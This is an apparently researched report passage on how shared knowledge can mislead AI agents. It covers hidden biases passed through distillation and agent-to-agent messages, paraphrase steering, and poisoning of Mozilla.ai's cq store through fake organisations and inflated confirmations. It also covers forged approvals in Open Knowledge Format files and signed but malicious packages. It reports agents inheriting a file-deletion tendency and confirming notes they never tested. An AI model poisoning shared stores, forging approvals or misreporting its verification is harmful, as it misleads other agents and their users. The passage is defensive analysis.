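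Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard checks of the training data would miss the signal. Recent work therefore looks inside the trained model. Egan and colleagues train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills the model learns vary with the task, so the method favours changes with a large average and a small variance across datasets. The researchers then exaggerate the change they find until the model mentions its favourite animal in answers on other subjects. This recovered the animal preferences without the researchers having to specify what to look for, but the method always returns some change, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in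 *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, needed only a single trained model and identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights.

For agents, the risk arises when developers train a new agent on records of an old one's work. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that a tendency to delete files can pass from one agent to another in this way.

### A preference that passes through messages

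Reading another agent's messages doesn't change a model's weights, but unrelated text in its context can still bias its answers. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a bias spreads between agents. They tried every three-digit number in the system prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and picked those that most increased its preference for a particular animal. The number 613, for example, made it favour lions.

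The researchers then told the first of six agents to love such a number and to spread this love. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked all six for their favourite animal. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the target animal, which made up less than 1 percent of the total.

Random numbers also changed the answers, so they are the right comparison. On average, the chosen numbers made the first agent name lions 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio fell to 5 for the third agent and about 2 for the sixth. By the sixth agent, the difference remained statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

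The underlying rates are less impressive than these ratios. The strongest number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often as the model normally did. No rate can exceed 100 percent, so the normal rate was at most 0.07 percent. With the same number, the sixth agent's rate was 9.4 times normal, so it named lions in fewer than 1 percent of its answers.

The researchers also tested truthfulness with three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared the ten numbers that had made a single agent most accurate with the ten that had made it least accurate.

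| Agent | Accuracy with "truthful" numbers | Accuracy with "deceitful" numbers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71.8% | 70.8% | 1.0 |
| Second | 73.8% | 73.2% | 0.6 |
| Third | 74.2% | 73.8% | 0.4 |

Without any conversation, the model scored 78.7 percent with neutral instructions and 63.4 percent with openly misaligned ones. Open instructions lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while the choice of number changed it by 1 point even for the first agent. The "truthful" numbers also lowered accuracy compared with neutral instructions, so most of the loss seems to come from the conversation itself. Openly persuasive texts also spread much more effectively in the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, although their measure of infection isn't directly comparable.

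A team that uses several models would also be harder to influence, because a number has its hidden association only in a particular model. The messages were also conspicuous, since the first agent openly promoted its love of a number. The version of *Thought Virus* at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the results better.

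### What reading the text can reveal

Ordinary wording can have a much stronger effect than these numbers show. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put a short story about a morning walk before an unrelated moral question. With the original story, Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94 percent probability. When they replaced the story's sentences with carefully chosen paraphrases, the model answered "yes" with 99.93 percent probability.

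To find the right paraphrases, they tested thousands of random combinations and estimated how much each wording shifted the answer. The effects roughly add up on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds of "yes" = constant + effect of wording 1 + effect of wording 2 + …

Each choice therefore multiplies the odds. If a model starts with a 1 percent chance of answering "yes" and ten choices each double the odds, the chance rises to about 91 percent. A reviewer could examine all ten sentences and find nothing wrong with any of them.

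The wordings often worked on other models, including some that reason before answering. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler knew the question in advance and allowed only two answers. They didn't test whether the effect passes between agents, and a summariser that rewrote the story would probably remove most of the effect.

A careful reader could catch some of the problems in these experiments. Someone with the current returns policy could easily spot the outdated one, the insults are obvious in the original messages, and an agent trying to make everyone love 613 is plainly odd. But reading would not reveal a preference in a list of random numbers or in the choice between two harmless paraphrases. The researchers detected those effects by comparing a model's answers with and without the suspect material. Anyone who runs a shared store could test a suspicious entry the same way, but they would only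 find effects on the questions they thought to ask.

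## Mozilla.ai's shared knowledge base for agents

Mozilla.ai is building cq, a public knowledge base where any coding agent could look up what other people's agents have learned. The Mozilla Foundation spun out the company and owns most of it. Peter Wilson, an engineer at Mozilla.ai, proposed cq in March 2026 as an agents' version of Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer each other's questions. A false note could mislead agents at many companies, so the proposal includes identity checks, reputation scores, filters and human review. Individuals and teams can already run cq for themselves. The public part contains only notes Mozilla.ai has added, so its defences against strangers remain largely untested.

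### How an agent uses cq

Mozilla.ai's *Introduction* to cq lists five tools that let an agent query the store before starting unfamiliar work, propose a new note, confirm a note that proved correct, flag one that is wrong or out of date, and see statistics about the store. A skill specifies when the agent should use each tool, so users rarely write notes themselves. At the end of a session, a user can have the agent look back for lessons it missed.

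In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, Wilson (as peteski22) gave an example from his own work. Because its training data were old, Claude Code often used components several major versions out of date when it wrote scripts for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other routine jobs. Wilson pointed this out, and the agent proposed a note. Later, in a different project, an agent running on an OpenAI model found the note, looked up the current versions on GitHub and used those. It then confirmed the note, which raised its confidence score.

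This note was fairly safe because it led the second agent to check GitHub instead of supplying the answer. If it had been wrong, the agent would have wasted a lookup. Many notes supply the answer, and an agent that trusts one has less reason to check it.

### What a knowledge unit contains

cq calls each note a knowledge unit and stores it in a fixed format. The table shows the format with the sample note about Stripe, whose figures are invented.

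| Field | What it contains | Sample note |
|---|---|---|
| id, version | Identifier and version number | Version 1.0.0 |
| domain | Subject tags | API, payments, error handling |
| insight | A summary, a longer explanation and a recommended action | Check the body for an error before treating a reply as a success |
| context | Programming languages, frameworks, environment and type of task | TypeScript, Python and Go; server-side; API integration |
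| evidence | Severity, confidence, confirmations, number of organisations, and dates of the first observation and latest confirmation | High; 0.94; 847; 312; January 2025 and February 2026 |
| provenance | Who proposed the unit, and who approved each move to a wider store | Two approvals, both by people |
| lifecycle | Status, kind of knowledge, rule for ageing, replacement and related units | Active; pitfall; 90 days; none; one related unit |

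A unit's context field affects how high it ranks in a search but does not exclude it from the results. Wilson wants a Python agent to see a useful lesson even if its author used TypeScript. This makes sense for a fact about Stripe, but it also means a unit can reach agents working in conditions where nobody has tested it.

A piece of knowledge can be a pitfall, a workaround or a tool recommendation. Wilson expects pitfalls to stay in the store permanently and workarounds to disappear once someone builds a better tool. Tool recommendations direct agents to particular products, so companies have a reason to submit them.

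The sample record has no field for the original evidence, such as the request that the first agent sent and the reply it got. A reviewer sees the agent's conclusion and a list of approvals. The record also has no count of agents that read the unit and did not confirm it, so 847 confirmations could come from 900 readers or 90,000.

### From a private note to a public one

cq has three tiers. The local store belongs to one user, the remote store to an organisation, and the global commons to everyone. Wilson's examples are an unexpected reply from a web service (local), a company database that needs a timeout of 30 seconds instead of 5 (remote), and a missing feature in one release of Three.js, a graphics library (global).

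A new unit normally enters the local store as soon as it passes an automatic filter. According to Mozilla.ai's *Architecture*, it starts with a confidence of 0.5. The user's own agent can then retrieve it before any person has read it. If a web page tricked the agent into proposing a false unit, that unit could therefore affect the user's later sessions.

The remote store is stricter. cq uploads local units automatically when the plugin starts, but other agents can't retrieve them until a person approves them. To reach the global commons, a unit needs a nomination and another human approval. Companies would first have their own reviewers remove confidential details. People outside companies could nominate units directly, with automatic filters and community review in place of internal review. An attacker would presumably nominate units directly, which leaves more of the screening to the people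 who review units for the commons.

The organisation keeps its copy of a nominated unit, and the nomination has its own record, which can be pending, accepted, rejected or synthesised. A reviewer synthesises nominations by combining several into one. In Wilson's example, three companies report in different words that payment services sometimes send the same notification more than once. The combined unit's instruction to agents is to store the identifier of each notification and ignore repeats.

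Before nomination, an agent also rewrites the unit in general terms, which can change the claim. Wilson describes a company whose agents found that an internal service needed a 15-second timeout during batch jobs, although its documentation said 5. Twelve agents in four teams confirmed this. The public version advises that internal services running batch jobs may need three times the documented timeout. The twelve confirmations concern one service at one company, so they provide very little support for the general rule.

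### The planned safeguards

Contributors would have to show who they are and which organisation runs their agent, through an ordinary login or a digital identity that works across platforms. Wilson wants people and organisations, not agents, to be accountable. But his proposed contributor agreement would free contributors from liability for what agents do with their units, so someone who spread false units might lose little more than their reputation.

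A contributor's reputation would grow when agents from other organisations confirmed their units. Under the design in *Architecture*, units from contributors with a good reputation would not get an easier review. This is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could post many trivial but true units and then slip in a false one under lighter checks. However, Wilson also suggests letting experienced contributors become reviewers. An attacker could build a reputation with trivial units, become a reviewer and approve a false unit from an accomplice. The proposal's ban on reviewing one's own units would not prevent this.

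Automatic filters would run at three points. When an agent proposes a unit, the filters would look for personal data, prompt injection, bias towards a vendor and poor quality. When someone nominates the unit for a wider store, the filters would check whether it is factually consistent and whether it creates a security risk. When another agent retrieves it, the filters would warn if it is disputed, ageing or low-confidence. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software can connect cq to several existing filters, including LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard and three similar filters missed most of the false compliance policies that Ahad and colleagues planted, so the check for factual consistency would have to work much better.

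If nobody confirms a unit for 90 days, its confidence begins to fall. The decline helps with outdated units, since agents should stop confirming them once they no longer work. It does not help with a false unit that agents keep confirming, and an attacker might need only one new confirmation every 90 days to keep a unit's confidence from falling. A true unit about a rare problem would lose confidence because few agents need it.

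Wilson also discusses having contributors deposit money or tokens with each new unit, which they would lose if the unit turned out to be bad. He warns that rich companies could then "pay to pollute", treating lost deposits as an advertising cost and filling the commons with advice such as "always use our product". He would therefore give deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review, and flag any contributor who submits unusually many units on one subject.

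He also suggests making it expensive to introduce a claim but cheap to confirm one. That would discourage spam, but it could help the rich company, which would pay once for its claim and then confirm it cheaply from many accounts.

### One false unit, step by step

Suppose Stripe correctly refuses excess requests with code 429, but a company's proxy server changes the code to 200 and leaves the error in the body. An agent at the company then makes an honest mistake and proposes a unit claiming that Stripe returns 200 "instead of 429".

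1. The filters find nothing wrong. The unit contains no personal data or suspicious commands, and its advice to check the body is reasonable.
2. Other agents at the company use the same proxy, see the same code and confirm the unit. A reviewer at the company approves it, quite reasonably, because it describes what happens there.
3. The agent removes company-specific details before the nomination. If the unit mentioned the proxy, this step would delete the only clue to the mistake.
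4. The reviewer for the global commons finds the claim plausible, since some web services do report errors in this way.
5. Agents elsewhere follow the advice. Their programs work in ordinary tests, because checking the body does no harm and Stripe has no reason to refuse a few test requests. Some of these agents confirm the unit.
6. One agent takes "instead of 429" literally and leaves out the code for handling a 429. Months later, on a busy day, Stripe refuses some requests and the program fails. The original session is long over, so the user may never connect the failure with the unit or flag it.

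The fifth step is the least certain. An agent should confirm a unit only if it has seen the claim hold, which here would require sending too many requests, but agents could easily treat a finished task as confirmation. In reply to peteski22, a commenter called popey, who works for a company that tests agent skills, argued that a confirmation may show only that an agent used the unit and nothing obviously broke. The launch announcement, *cq*, says that knowledge "earns trust through use, not authority", but use can expose only errors that show up during the task.

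An agent that had no proxy and hit Stripe's limit could flag the unit as wrong. One such careful flag should count for more than hundreds of casual confirmations.

### Why three confirmations can outweigh 800

Wilson argues that three confirmations from three independent organisations may deserve more confidence than 800 from two. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a unit is equally likely to be true or false at first, and that agents always confirm a true unit when they test it. A false unit can still look true for two reasons. There is a 20 percent chance that something in an organisation's setup, such as the proxy, misleads all its agents. If not, each agent has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake of its own. The chance that one agent wrongly confirms the unit is therefore

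0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

Three agents from unrelated organisations would all confirm a false unit with probability 0.24³, or about 1.4 percent. If all three confirm a unit, the odds that it is true are about 72 to 1.

Now suppose that 400 agents in each of two organisations test the unit and all confirm it. They are extremely unlikely to have all made separate mistakes, so we can ignore that possibility. But there is still a 4 percent chance (0.20²) that the setup at both organisations is misleading. The odds are 25 to 1, and adding another thousand agents at the same two organisations would not improve them.

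| Confirmations (invented numbers) | Chance that a false unit gets them | Odds that the unit is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 3 independent organisations | 1.4% | 72 to 1 |
| 800 agents, 2 independent organisations | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| 3 agents, 3 organisations, one shared model | 11% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 agents, 3 fake organisations with one owner | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The advantage of the three organisations depends on how careful their agents are. If each agent made its own mistakes 20 percent of the time instead of 5, the odds after three confirmations would be only about 21 to 1, slightly worse than after the 800. A good confidence score would therefore use both the number of agents and the number of organisations, both of which cq's format records.

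### Fake organisations

A system that counts organisations gives attackers a reason to invent them. In the table's last row, one attacker controls all three organisations and would have confirmed the unit whether it was true or not, so their confirmations provide no evidence. Even a 5 percent chance that the three organisations were fakes of this kind would lower the odds from 72 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The 800 confirmations would then be stronger evidence, provided that the two organisations behind them were known to be real.

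A commenter called raphman raised this problem at the launch. Few people would spend years writing good answers on the original Stack Overflow just to plant one malicious one, raphman argued, but bots could quickly build a similar record by submitting trivial units and vouching for each other.

Another commenter, perfmode, cited a 2005 result by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score can fully resist fake identities if it is the same for every observer and depends only on the pattern of endorsements. An attacker can copy the entire community, creating a fake account for each real one and reproducing the endorsements between them. Because the two patterns are identical, each fake account gets the same score as the real account it copies.

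perfmode's alternative is for each user to start from a few people or organisations they already trust and follow endorsements outwards from there. A ring of fake accounts then has no influence until somebody in the trusted network endorses one of them. As a third commenter pointed out, an attacker can earn that endorsement with helpful units and turn malicious later. perfmode agreed that this was a real weakness. The method also needs a starting point, which a new user may not have. One suggestion was a default list of trusted organisations that users could edit, similar to the list that lets a web browser recognise genuine sites.

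Mozilla.ai has not yet decided how it will count organisations in the public commons. People sign in to the hosted service with a GitHub or Google account, which anyone can create for free. Logging in this way identifies a returning account but doesn't prove that the account belongs to a separate organisation.

### Agents built on the same model

Real organisations can also share a source of error. If a unit claimed that an outdated component was still the newest version, agents whose model was trained on the same old data might all confirm it from memory. In the table's third row, there is a 10 percent chance that the shared model misleads every agent like this. Three confirmations then give odds of about 9 to 1. Confirmations from three hundred organisations using the same model could raise the odds only to 10 to 1, because the same error would mislead all their agents.

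*Architecture* addresses this by recording the model family behind each confirmation. When an agent retrieves a unit, it gets the number of confirmations from each family and can judge how varied they are. The design does not lower the confidence of a unit that only one family has confirmed, so the benefit depends on whether the reading agent takes this variety into account. The record could also be false, since people who run their own agents could presumably report any model. Even different model families can share a mistake, because they learn from much of the same web text.

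### Poisoning and the limits of review

raphman also asked what would stop a bot from telling everyone to download the latest version of a programming tool from a malicious address. By 28 March, several days after the launch, nobody from Mozilla.ai had answered this under peteski22's *Show HN* post. The company's replies are in the proposal and in a later blog post.

Another commenter said their team had considered hosting a marketplace for skills but decided it was too risky, because legitimate and malicious instructions to install software look alike. cq could reduce this risk by refusing units that tell agents to install anything, but it would then lose many useful ones, including most tool recommendations.

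The proposal relies on human reviewers to catch what the filters miss. Wilson says reviewers judge whether a unit looks correct, general and safe, but do not verify the observation, because they cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent was working. He calls this a pragmatic choice and compares it to the standard on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia.

Comparing cq to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow is too generous to cq. Wikipedia's policy is to cite published sources that readers can check, and a programmer who copies an answer from Stack Overflow usually notices if it fails. But an agent may use a knowledge unit from cq without its user ever seeing it.

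Wilson is also too pessimistic about checking. A reviewer can check in minutes whether a release of Three.js lacks a feature, or which version of a GitHub component is current. One commenter proposed testing each claim in a container with dummy data and publishing the test along with the unit. Others objected that this would catch only some false claims, and that attackers could overload the system with claims to test. Both objections are fair, but for claims that can be tested this way, a test that anyone can repeat would still be much better evidence than a reviewer's impression.

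Tired or hurried reviewers are another concern. Wilson suggests showing them two or three units at a time, at natural breaks in their work, and taking away the privileges of those who often approve bad units. He also asks whether human review could cope with millions of contributions. A rough calculation suggests it could if reviewers only judged plausibility. At one minute each, a million units would take about 16,700 hours, or nine people working full-time for a year. Trying to reproduce each claim, at half an hour per unit, would take almost 280 people for a year.

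In *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai acknowledges that people tend to approve whatever an automated system suggests. It added a check called VIBE✓, developed by Lauren Mushro, a specialist in responsible AI. According to HN Showcase, its creators were responding to concerns about security and trust in the launch discussion. When an agent reviews a session for lessons, VIBE✓ sorts each proposed unit into one of three groups before the user decides what to do with it. Clean units go to the user unchanged, those with mild concerns come with a one-line reason, and those with serious concerns come with a suggested rewrite.

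The check should help honest users avoid publishing secrets. In one of Mozilla.ai's examples, a unit about a database error includes the address of an internal server. The check could also catch an unsafe fix, such as speeding up a program by removing a step that validates data. But it does little against poisoning, because an attacker can approve their own malicious unit. Mozilla.ai advises against automating the part of VIBE✓ that deals with vulnerabilities, yet describes a process that automatically assesses every unit for them. It admits that developers under deadline pressure may still approve units without proper scrutiny, and that VIBE✓ does not replace filters on the server.

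### Who can write to the public commons

Mozilla.ai launched a hosted service, *cq exchange*, no later than 22 May 2026. Users get a private store they can reach from any machine, and their agents can read the global commons. At launch, Mozilla.ai chose the units in the commons, and nobody outside the company could add or nominate any. In the announcement, Mozilla.ai promised shared private stores for organisations and a way for outsiders to contribute to the commons.

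Neither was available by 22 November. *Introduction* still described both as planned, and it described the commons as a collection supplied by Mozilla.ai. In the meantime, teams can run their own server to share units among their members.

The delay is consistent with the original plan, which starts with a read-only commons and later lets outsiders write to it, subject to identity checks, reputation and human review. It also keeps out the fake organisations and paid polluters for now, though a mistake by Mozilla.ai's staff or a break-in to one of their accounts could still put a false unit in front of every reader. Nobody has yet seen how the commons would cope with hostile contributors, and the success or failure of the current version is little evidence of how it would.

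Stack Overflow (2026) has been less cautious and has accepted outside posts to its own service for agents since the beta opened on 10 June. Agents can post unsolved problems, short accounts of something they learned, and general designs. Each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account, and the agent's record affects that person's reputation. If readers give more weight to old, well-established accounts, it is harder to gain their trust with a fake account than with a new GitHub login.

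The service awards reputation for verifying other agents' posts, not for writing new ones. An agent that verifies a post also reports what it had to change and under which conditions the solution worked. Such a report could have shown that the claim in the false Stripe unit held only behind one company's proxy. But the reward also gives people a reason to have their agents verify as many posts as possible, whether or not the agents have tested them.

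It is less clear how firmly a person controls what an agent publishes there. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that every post requires human approval. Stack Overflow's announcement describes a weaker safeguard, a skill file that tells the agent to show its user the draft before publishing. An agent might fail to follow that instruction in a long session, and an attacker could delete it. cq's remote store makes approval harder to skip, because the server withholds each unit from other agents until a reviewer accepts it.

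## Recording and checking where knowledge came from

The sample note in cq leaves out the reply from Stripe that led an agent to write it. Google's Open Knowledge Format (OKF) has a field for such sources. OKF is a way of laying out text files that give agents background knowledge, such as what a database table contains or how a company calculates its revenue. McVeety and Hormati (2026) explain in *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust* that version 0.2 responds to a worry about files that agents write themselves. Colleagues can hold a person responsible for a wiki page that person wrote, but nobody is responsible in this way for ten thousand pages that an agent generates overnight.

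### Five questions about a file

Each OKF file covers one concept in ordinary text, with a block of labelled fields at the top. Version 0.2, released on 24 July 2026, adds optional fields for answering five questions. The table gives examples from Acme, a retailer that Google invented to demonstrate the format. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Open Knowledge Format Adds Five Trust Signals* reproduces some of Acme's files.

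| Question | Where OKF records the answer | Acme's revenue files |
|---|---|---|
| What is it based on? | sources | The revenue policy and a description of the sales database |
| How far can a reader trust it? | generated, verified | An agent wrote it on 30 June 2026, and a finance executive confirmed it on 1 July |
| Is it still true? | stale_after | Check again after 31 December 2026 |
| Is it the current version? | status | Stable |
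| Did this number come from the approved calculation? | A special type of file, called an Attested Computation | An approved query, and a program that checks each run |

Software can read these fields without reading the rest of the file. McVeety and Hormati present this mainly as a way to save tokens, but it also helps security. If a program leaves out every unverified file, an injected instruction in one of them never reaches the model.

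The filtering has to happen outside the model to have this benefit. Google's Knowledge Catalog, a service that can store OKF files, lets agents search by status or expiry date. According to PPC Land's *Google turns a 9-concept OKF bundle into 17 access-controlled catalog entries*, agents can't search by who verified a file, so they have to fetch the records and then sort them. If the developer leaves that sorting to the model, the model may have read the unverified text before rejecting it.

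### Who wrote it and who checked it

The "generated" field records who or what produced the current text and the date of the last real change. The "verified" field lists those who have confirmed the text against its sources or the thing it describes. OKF keeps the two fields separate because the writer and the checker can be different. In both fields, a person's name has the prefix "human:" and an automatic job's name has the prefix "process:", while agents are listed by name and version.

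The reader's software uses the "verified" field to assign each file one of three trust tiers. A file that nobody and nothing has confirmed is unverified, one confirmed only by agents or automatic jobs is machine-confirmed, and one confirmed by at least one person is human-reviewed. A company could restrict its executives' dashboard to human-reviewed figures and accept lower tiers in a test system. The tiers are only advice, and OKF does not block access to anything.

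A file can keep its tier after its text has changed. *okf 0.2.0*, an independent program by W4G1 for reading OKF files, includes sample output in which a revenue file counts as human-reviewed. A person confirmed the file on 25 June, but an agent last changed it on 28 June, so nobody had reviewed the current text. The rule depends only on whether a person appears in the list. Comparing the two dates would catch this, and is worth adding for anyone who relies on the tiers.

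A file's tier also does not reflect the tiers of its sources. A person may have confirmed a file that relies on three others nobody has checked. Software can at least detect this by following the sources field from file to file.

OKF lets each source have an author, a date of last change and a usage count, and leaves readers to weigh these themselves rather than giving them a trust score. Acme's database description, for example, has 1,240 uses. McVeety and Hormati argue that a score is subjective, doesn't carry over from one reader to another, and is out of date as soon as someone writes it down. Leaving the judgment to readers is sensible, since a bank and a hobbyist need different levels of certainty. But the raw signals can mislead too. An attacker could inflate a usage count, as the ClawHavoc attackers inflated downloads, and an outdated policy may be the one everybody still uses.

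### A revenue figure with a receipt

An agent asked for a company's revenue can write its own database query and get a plausible but wrong number. Acme's revenue file therefore contains an approved query. It selects delivered orders from a given year that are at least 30 days old, converts each amount to dollars at that day's exchange rate, and adds them up. The agent may set only the year.

1. The agent supplies the year.
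2. The query runs in BigQuery, Google's database service. This produces a receipt with a job number, the text of the query that ran, and the result.
3. A program called an attester, which contains no language model, compares the query that ran with the approved one. It first removes comments and evens out spacing and capital letters, so that only real differences count.
4. The attester also compares the figure that the agent wants to show with the result. If either comparison fails, the software withholds the figure.

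Suppose Acme has three orders, for $100, €100 and ¥10,000, and that a euro is worth $1.10 and a yen $0.0065. The approved query gives 100 + 110 + 65, or $275. An agent that added a filter for orders in dollars would report $100. An agent that dropped the join that looks up exchange rates and added up the unconverted amounts would report 10,200. The attester rejects both because the text of the query has changed, a check that requires no knowledge of currencies.

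The attester would also reject a correct query with its conditions in a different order, but this is a minor drawback because the agent has no reason to rewrite the query. The attester has a clear advantage over the language models that review skills on ClawHub, because persuasive text cannot get it to approve something.

Passing the check means only that the approved query ran. If the agent misunderstands "last year" and fills in the wrong year, the figure still passes. The query itself can also be faulty. If the exchange-rate table has no entry for a day, Acme's query can't convert that day's foreign orders to dollars and leaves them out of the sum without an error message. The result also depends on when the query runs. On 31 December it would omit nearly all of that month's orders because they are less than 30 days old, but in February it would include them, and both figures for the year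 would pass the check.

The check also depends on where the receipt comes from. In Acme's case, an agent runs the query by following instructions in a skill. If that agent could also write the receipt, it could put the approved query next to an invented result. The attester should therefore use the job number to get the query and the result directly from BigQuery.

McVeety and Hormati add that the check would fail if someone replaced the approved query in the file. This holds only if the attester has its own copy of the approved version, because otherwise it would compare the altered query with itself.

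### How an outdated definition passes

Suppose Acme's finance department decides in January 2027 to count orders after 60 days instead of 30. The file still contains the old query until someone updates it. An agent runs that query, the two texts match, and the attester approves a figure calculated under last year's policy. The attester has no information about the policy and is not meant to check it.

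The expiry date covers this case. Acme's finance team re-approves its policies every January, so the revenue file expires on 31 December 2026. From the next day, any program can detect that the file needs to be checked again by comparing the expiry date with the current date. OKF uses a fixed date instead of a period such as "90 days", so whether the file has expired doesn't depend on when an agent first read it.

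But an expiry date is a guess about when something will change. Acme's files include a formula for gross margin that the company replaced in February 2026, one month after the usual round of approvals. If finance had approved the old formula in January with an expiry date in December, it would have seemed current for another ten months. Someone had to mark it as deprecated. The old formula left out the cost of shipping, so an agent that kept using it would have reported margins that were too high.

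The OKF files don't include the receipt or the attester's verdict. If an agent saves the revenue figure as a memory entry, a later reader can't tell from those files whether the figure passed the attester's check. The software would have to store the receipt with the figure.

### What is declared and what is proved

Most OKF fields can be filled in without proof. PPC Land notes that the format has no authentication or signatures, and the outline of the specification in *okf 0.2.0* lists no section on them. Anyone who can edit a file can add a line saying that the head of finance approved it. In *okf 0.2.6*, a later version of the same program, users set their own identity by entering a name such as "human:sarah" as an option. An agent that followed an injected instruction could also add a false approval, and other agents' software would then put the file in the highest tier.

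| Statement | What supports it in OKF | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wrote this on 30 June | A line of text | Who wrote the line |
| J. Smith approved it on 1 July | A line of text | Whether Smith did, and which wording Smith saw |
| It is valid until 31 December | A line of text | Whether the policy has changed since |
| This figure came from the approved query | A comparison with the receipt | Whether the query is right and the data are correct |

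Records outside the file can support the declarations. Many teams will keep their OKF files in Git, which shows the account that supposedly made each change. Knowledge Catalog lets only accounts with the right permission write to it, but those accounts can still enter somebody else's name. A company could prevent this by accepting a line about Smith's approval only when it comes from Smith's own account.

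In June 2026 therealfatleeadama, in *okf*, proposed adding a warning to the first version of the specification that OKF does not guarantee authenticity and that software must treat the contents as data, never as instructions. The warning would be just as useful for version 0.2, because even a file in the highest tier can contain an injected instruction.

### What a signature would add

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a file, software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits that exact file, and nobody can sign an altered file without the private key. A hash alone offers less protection, because an attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make them match.

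The company Lemma released signing software for OKF within days of the format's first version. According to Lemma's *From readable knowledge to verifiable knowledge*, each signature covers the text and the fields together. Otherwise, someone could change the title or listed sources without altering the signed text.

If the agent that wrote the revenue file signs it, the signature on a line about Smith's approval proves only that someone with the agent's key signed that line. To prove the approval, Smith has to sign the same text with a key that the agent can't use.

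The reader must also know in advance whose key to expect. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns against relying on a public key that comes with the record, since a forger can include their own. AIR, for example, could have signed its false Stitch documentation with a key tied to its look-alike domain. The signature would have been valid, but it wouldn't have protected a user who didn't notice the wrong domain.

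An attacker may also remove the signature. Lemma's software gives each file one of three results: verified, unverified or failed. A program that doesn't support the signatures ignores them and reads the file as usual. Signing therefore helps only readers whose software refuses unsigned files, or at least treats them with more caution.

### Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA

Software developers already use signed records of origin for packages, and three projects provide most of the tools. Sigstore makes signing easier. A publisher logs in with an existing account, gets a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs with it, so there is no long-lived private key to lose. According to API Evangelist, Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records what somebody signed and when, in a form that makes later tampering evident. The in-toto project provides a format for signed statements about the steps in making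 software, such as that a certain build service produced a package from specific source code. SLSA specifies what a statement about a build must contain and defines levels of protection for the build service.

Red Hat has adapted these tools to agents. In *Who really built that?*, it describes signing an agent card, a document that describes an agent to other software. Before accepting the card, that software checks the signature, checks that the signer is the expected code repository and workflow, looks for the entry in Rekor, and reads which source the agent came from. The check on who signed the card is easy to leave out, but without it, a card signed by a stranger would pass.

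Like a SLSA statement, OKF's receipt records what ran and what it produced. The main difference is that OKF does not require anyone to sign the receipt.

### How far signing has reached skills

Some agent skills are now signed, but signing is still mostly optional. NVIDIA has adopted a format that the Open Source Security Foundation created for signing AI models. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the skill's whole directory, including scripts and reference files. If someone adds a file after signing, the strict version of the check fails. This check would have helped against the Paperclip attacker, who added a malicious guide and left the main skill files looking ordinary.

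NVIDIA signs a skill after it has been scanned and given a descriptive card, as in the checkpoint proposed for ClawHub. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Skill Trust Pipeline*, reviewers must also be able to tell whether the skill has only the permissions it needs and whether tests show that it improves an agent's work. The signature then ties all this to one exact directory. NVIDIA states that signing "does not prove a skill is safe".

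Users need NVIDIA's certificate to check the signatures, and the instructions tell them to download it from NVIDIA's GitHub repository for skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the certificate and the skills. Users would be safer if they kept an earlier copy of the certificate or compared the downloaded one with a copy from another source.

NVIDIA observes that many registries can identify who uploaded an item, but far fewer let users check the item itself after downloading it. haiku.skills' *Signing and verification* describes a small open-source library that supports Sigstore, but only for users who install an extra component. Without that component, skills load as usual. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026) reports that in October OKF still left signing to outside tools such as signed-okf, and that Google offered no official program for checking whether a file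 follows the format.

### Malicious packages with valid records

A malicious package can have a valid record of origin. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under 42 names belonging to TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript tools. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, puts the affected tools' combined downloads at millions a week. The packages contained a worm that stole access keys from the systems developers use to build software, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

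SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the packages got valid attestations.

1. The attacker copied TanStack's public repository and proposed a change to the original. One of TanStack's automatic workflows had unsafe settings, so it ran the attacker's code with the permissions of the real project.
2. That code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse to save time.
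3. TanStack's own release workflow later loaded the files. They searched the build machine's memory for a token that identified the workflow, and used it to sign the malicious packages through Sigstore and publish them on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines, so a user who checked that each package came from the expected place would have accepted it. The attacker did not need to forge anything because they had got malicious code into the process that produces the genuine records.

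Kurmi reported that the packages had attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA corrects this to Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs a record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from affecting one another and to prevent them from accessing the signing keys. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. Level 3 would not help if the malicious code were in the project's source, since the service would build that code correctly and sign an accurate record of the build.

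Two other checks could have helped. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test had found a problem. Software that watched for new packages from failed runs could have sent an alert within minutes. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source on separate machines and noticed that the results differed.

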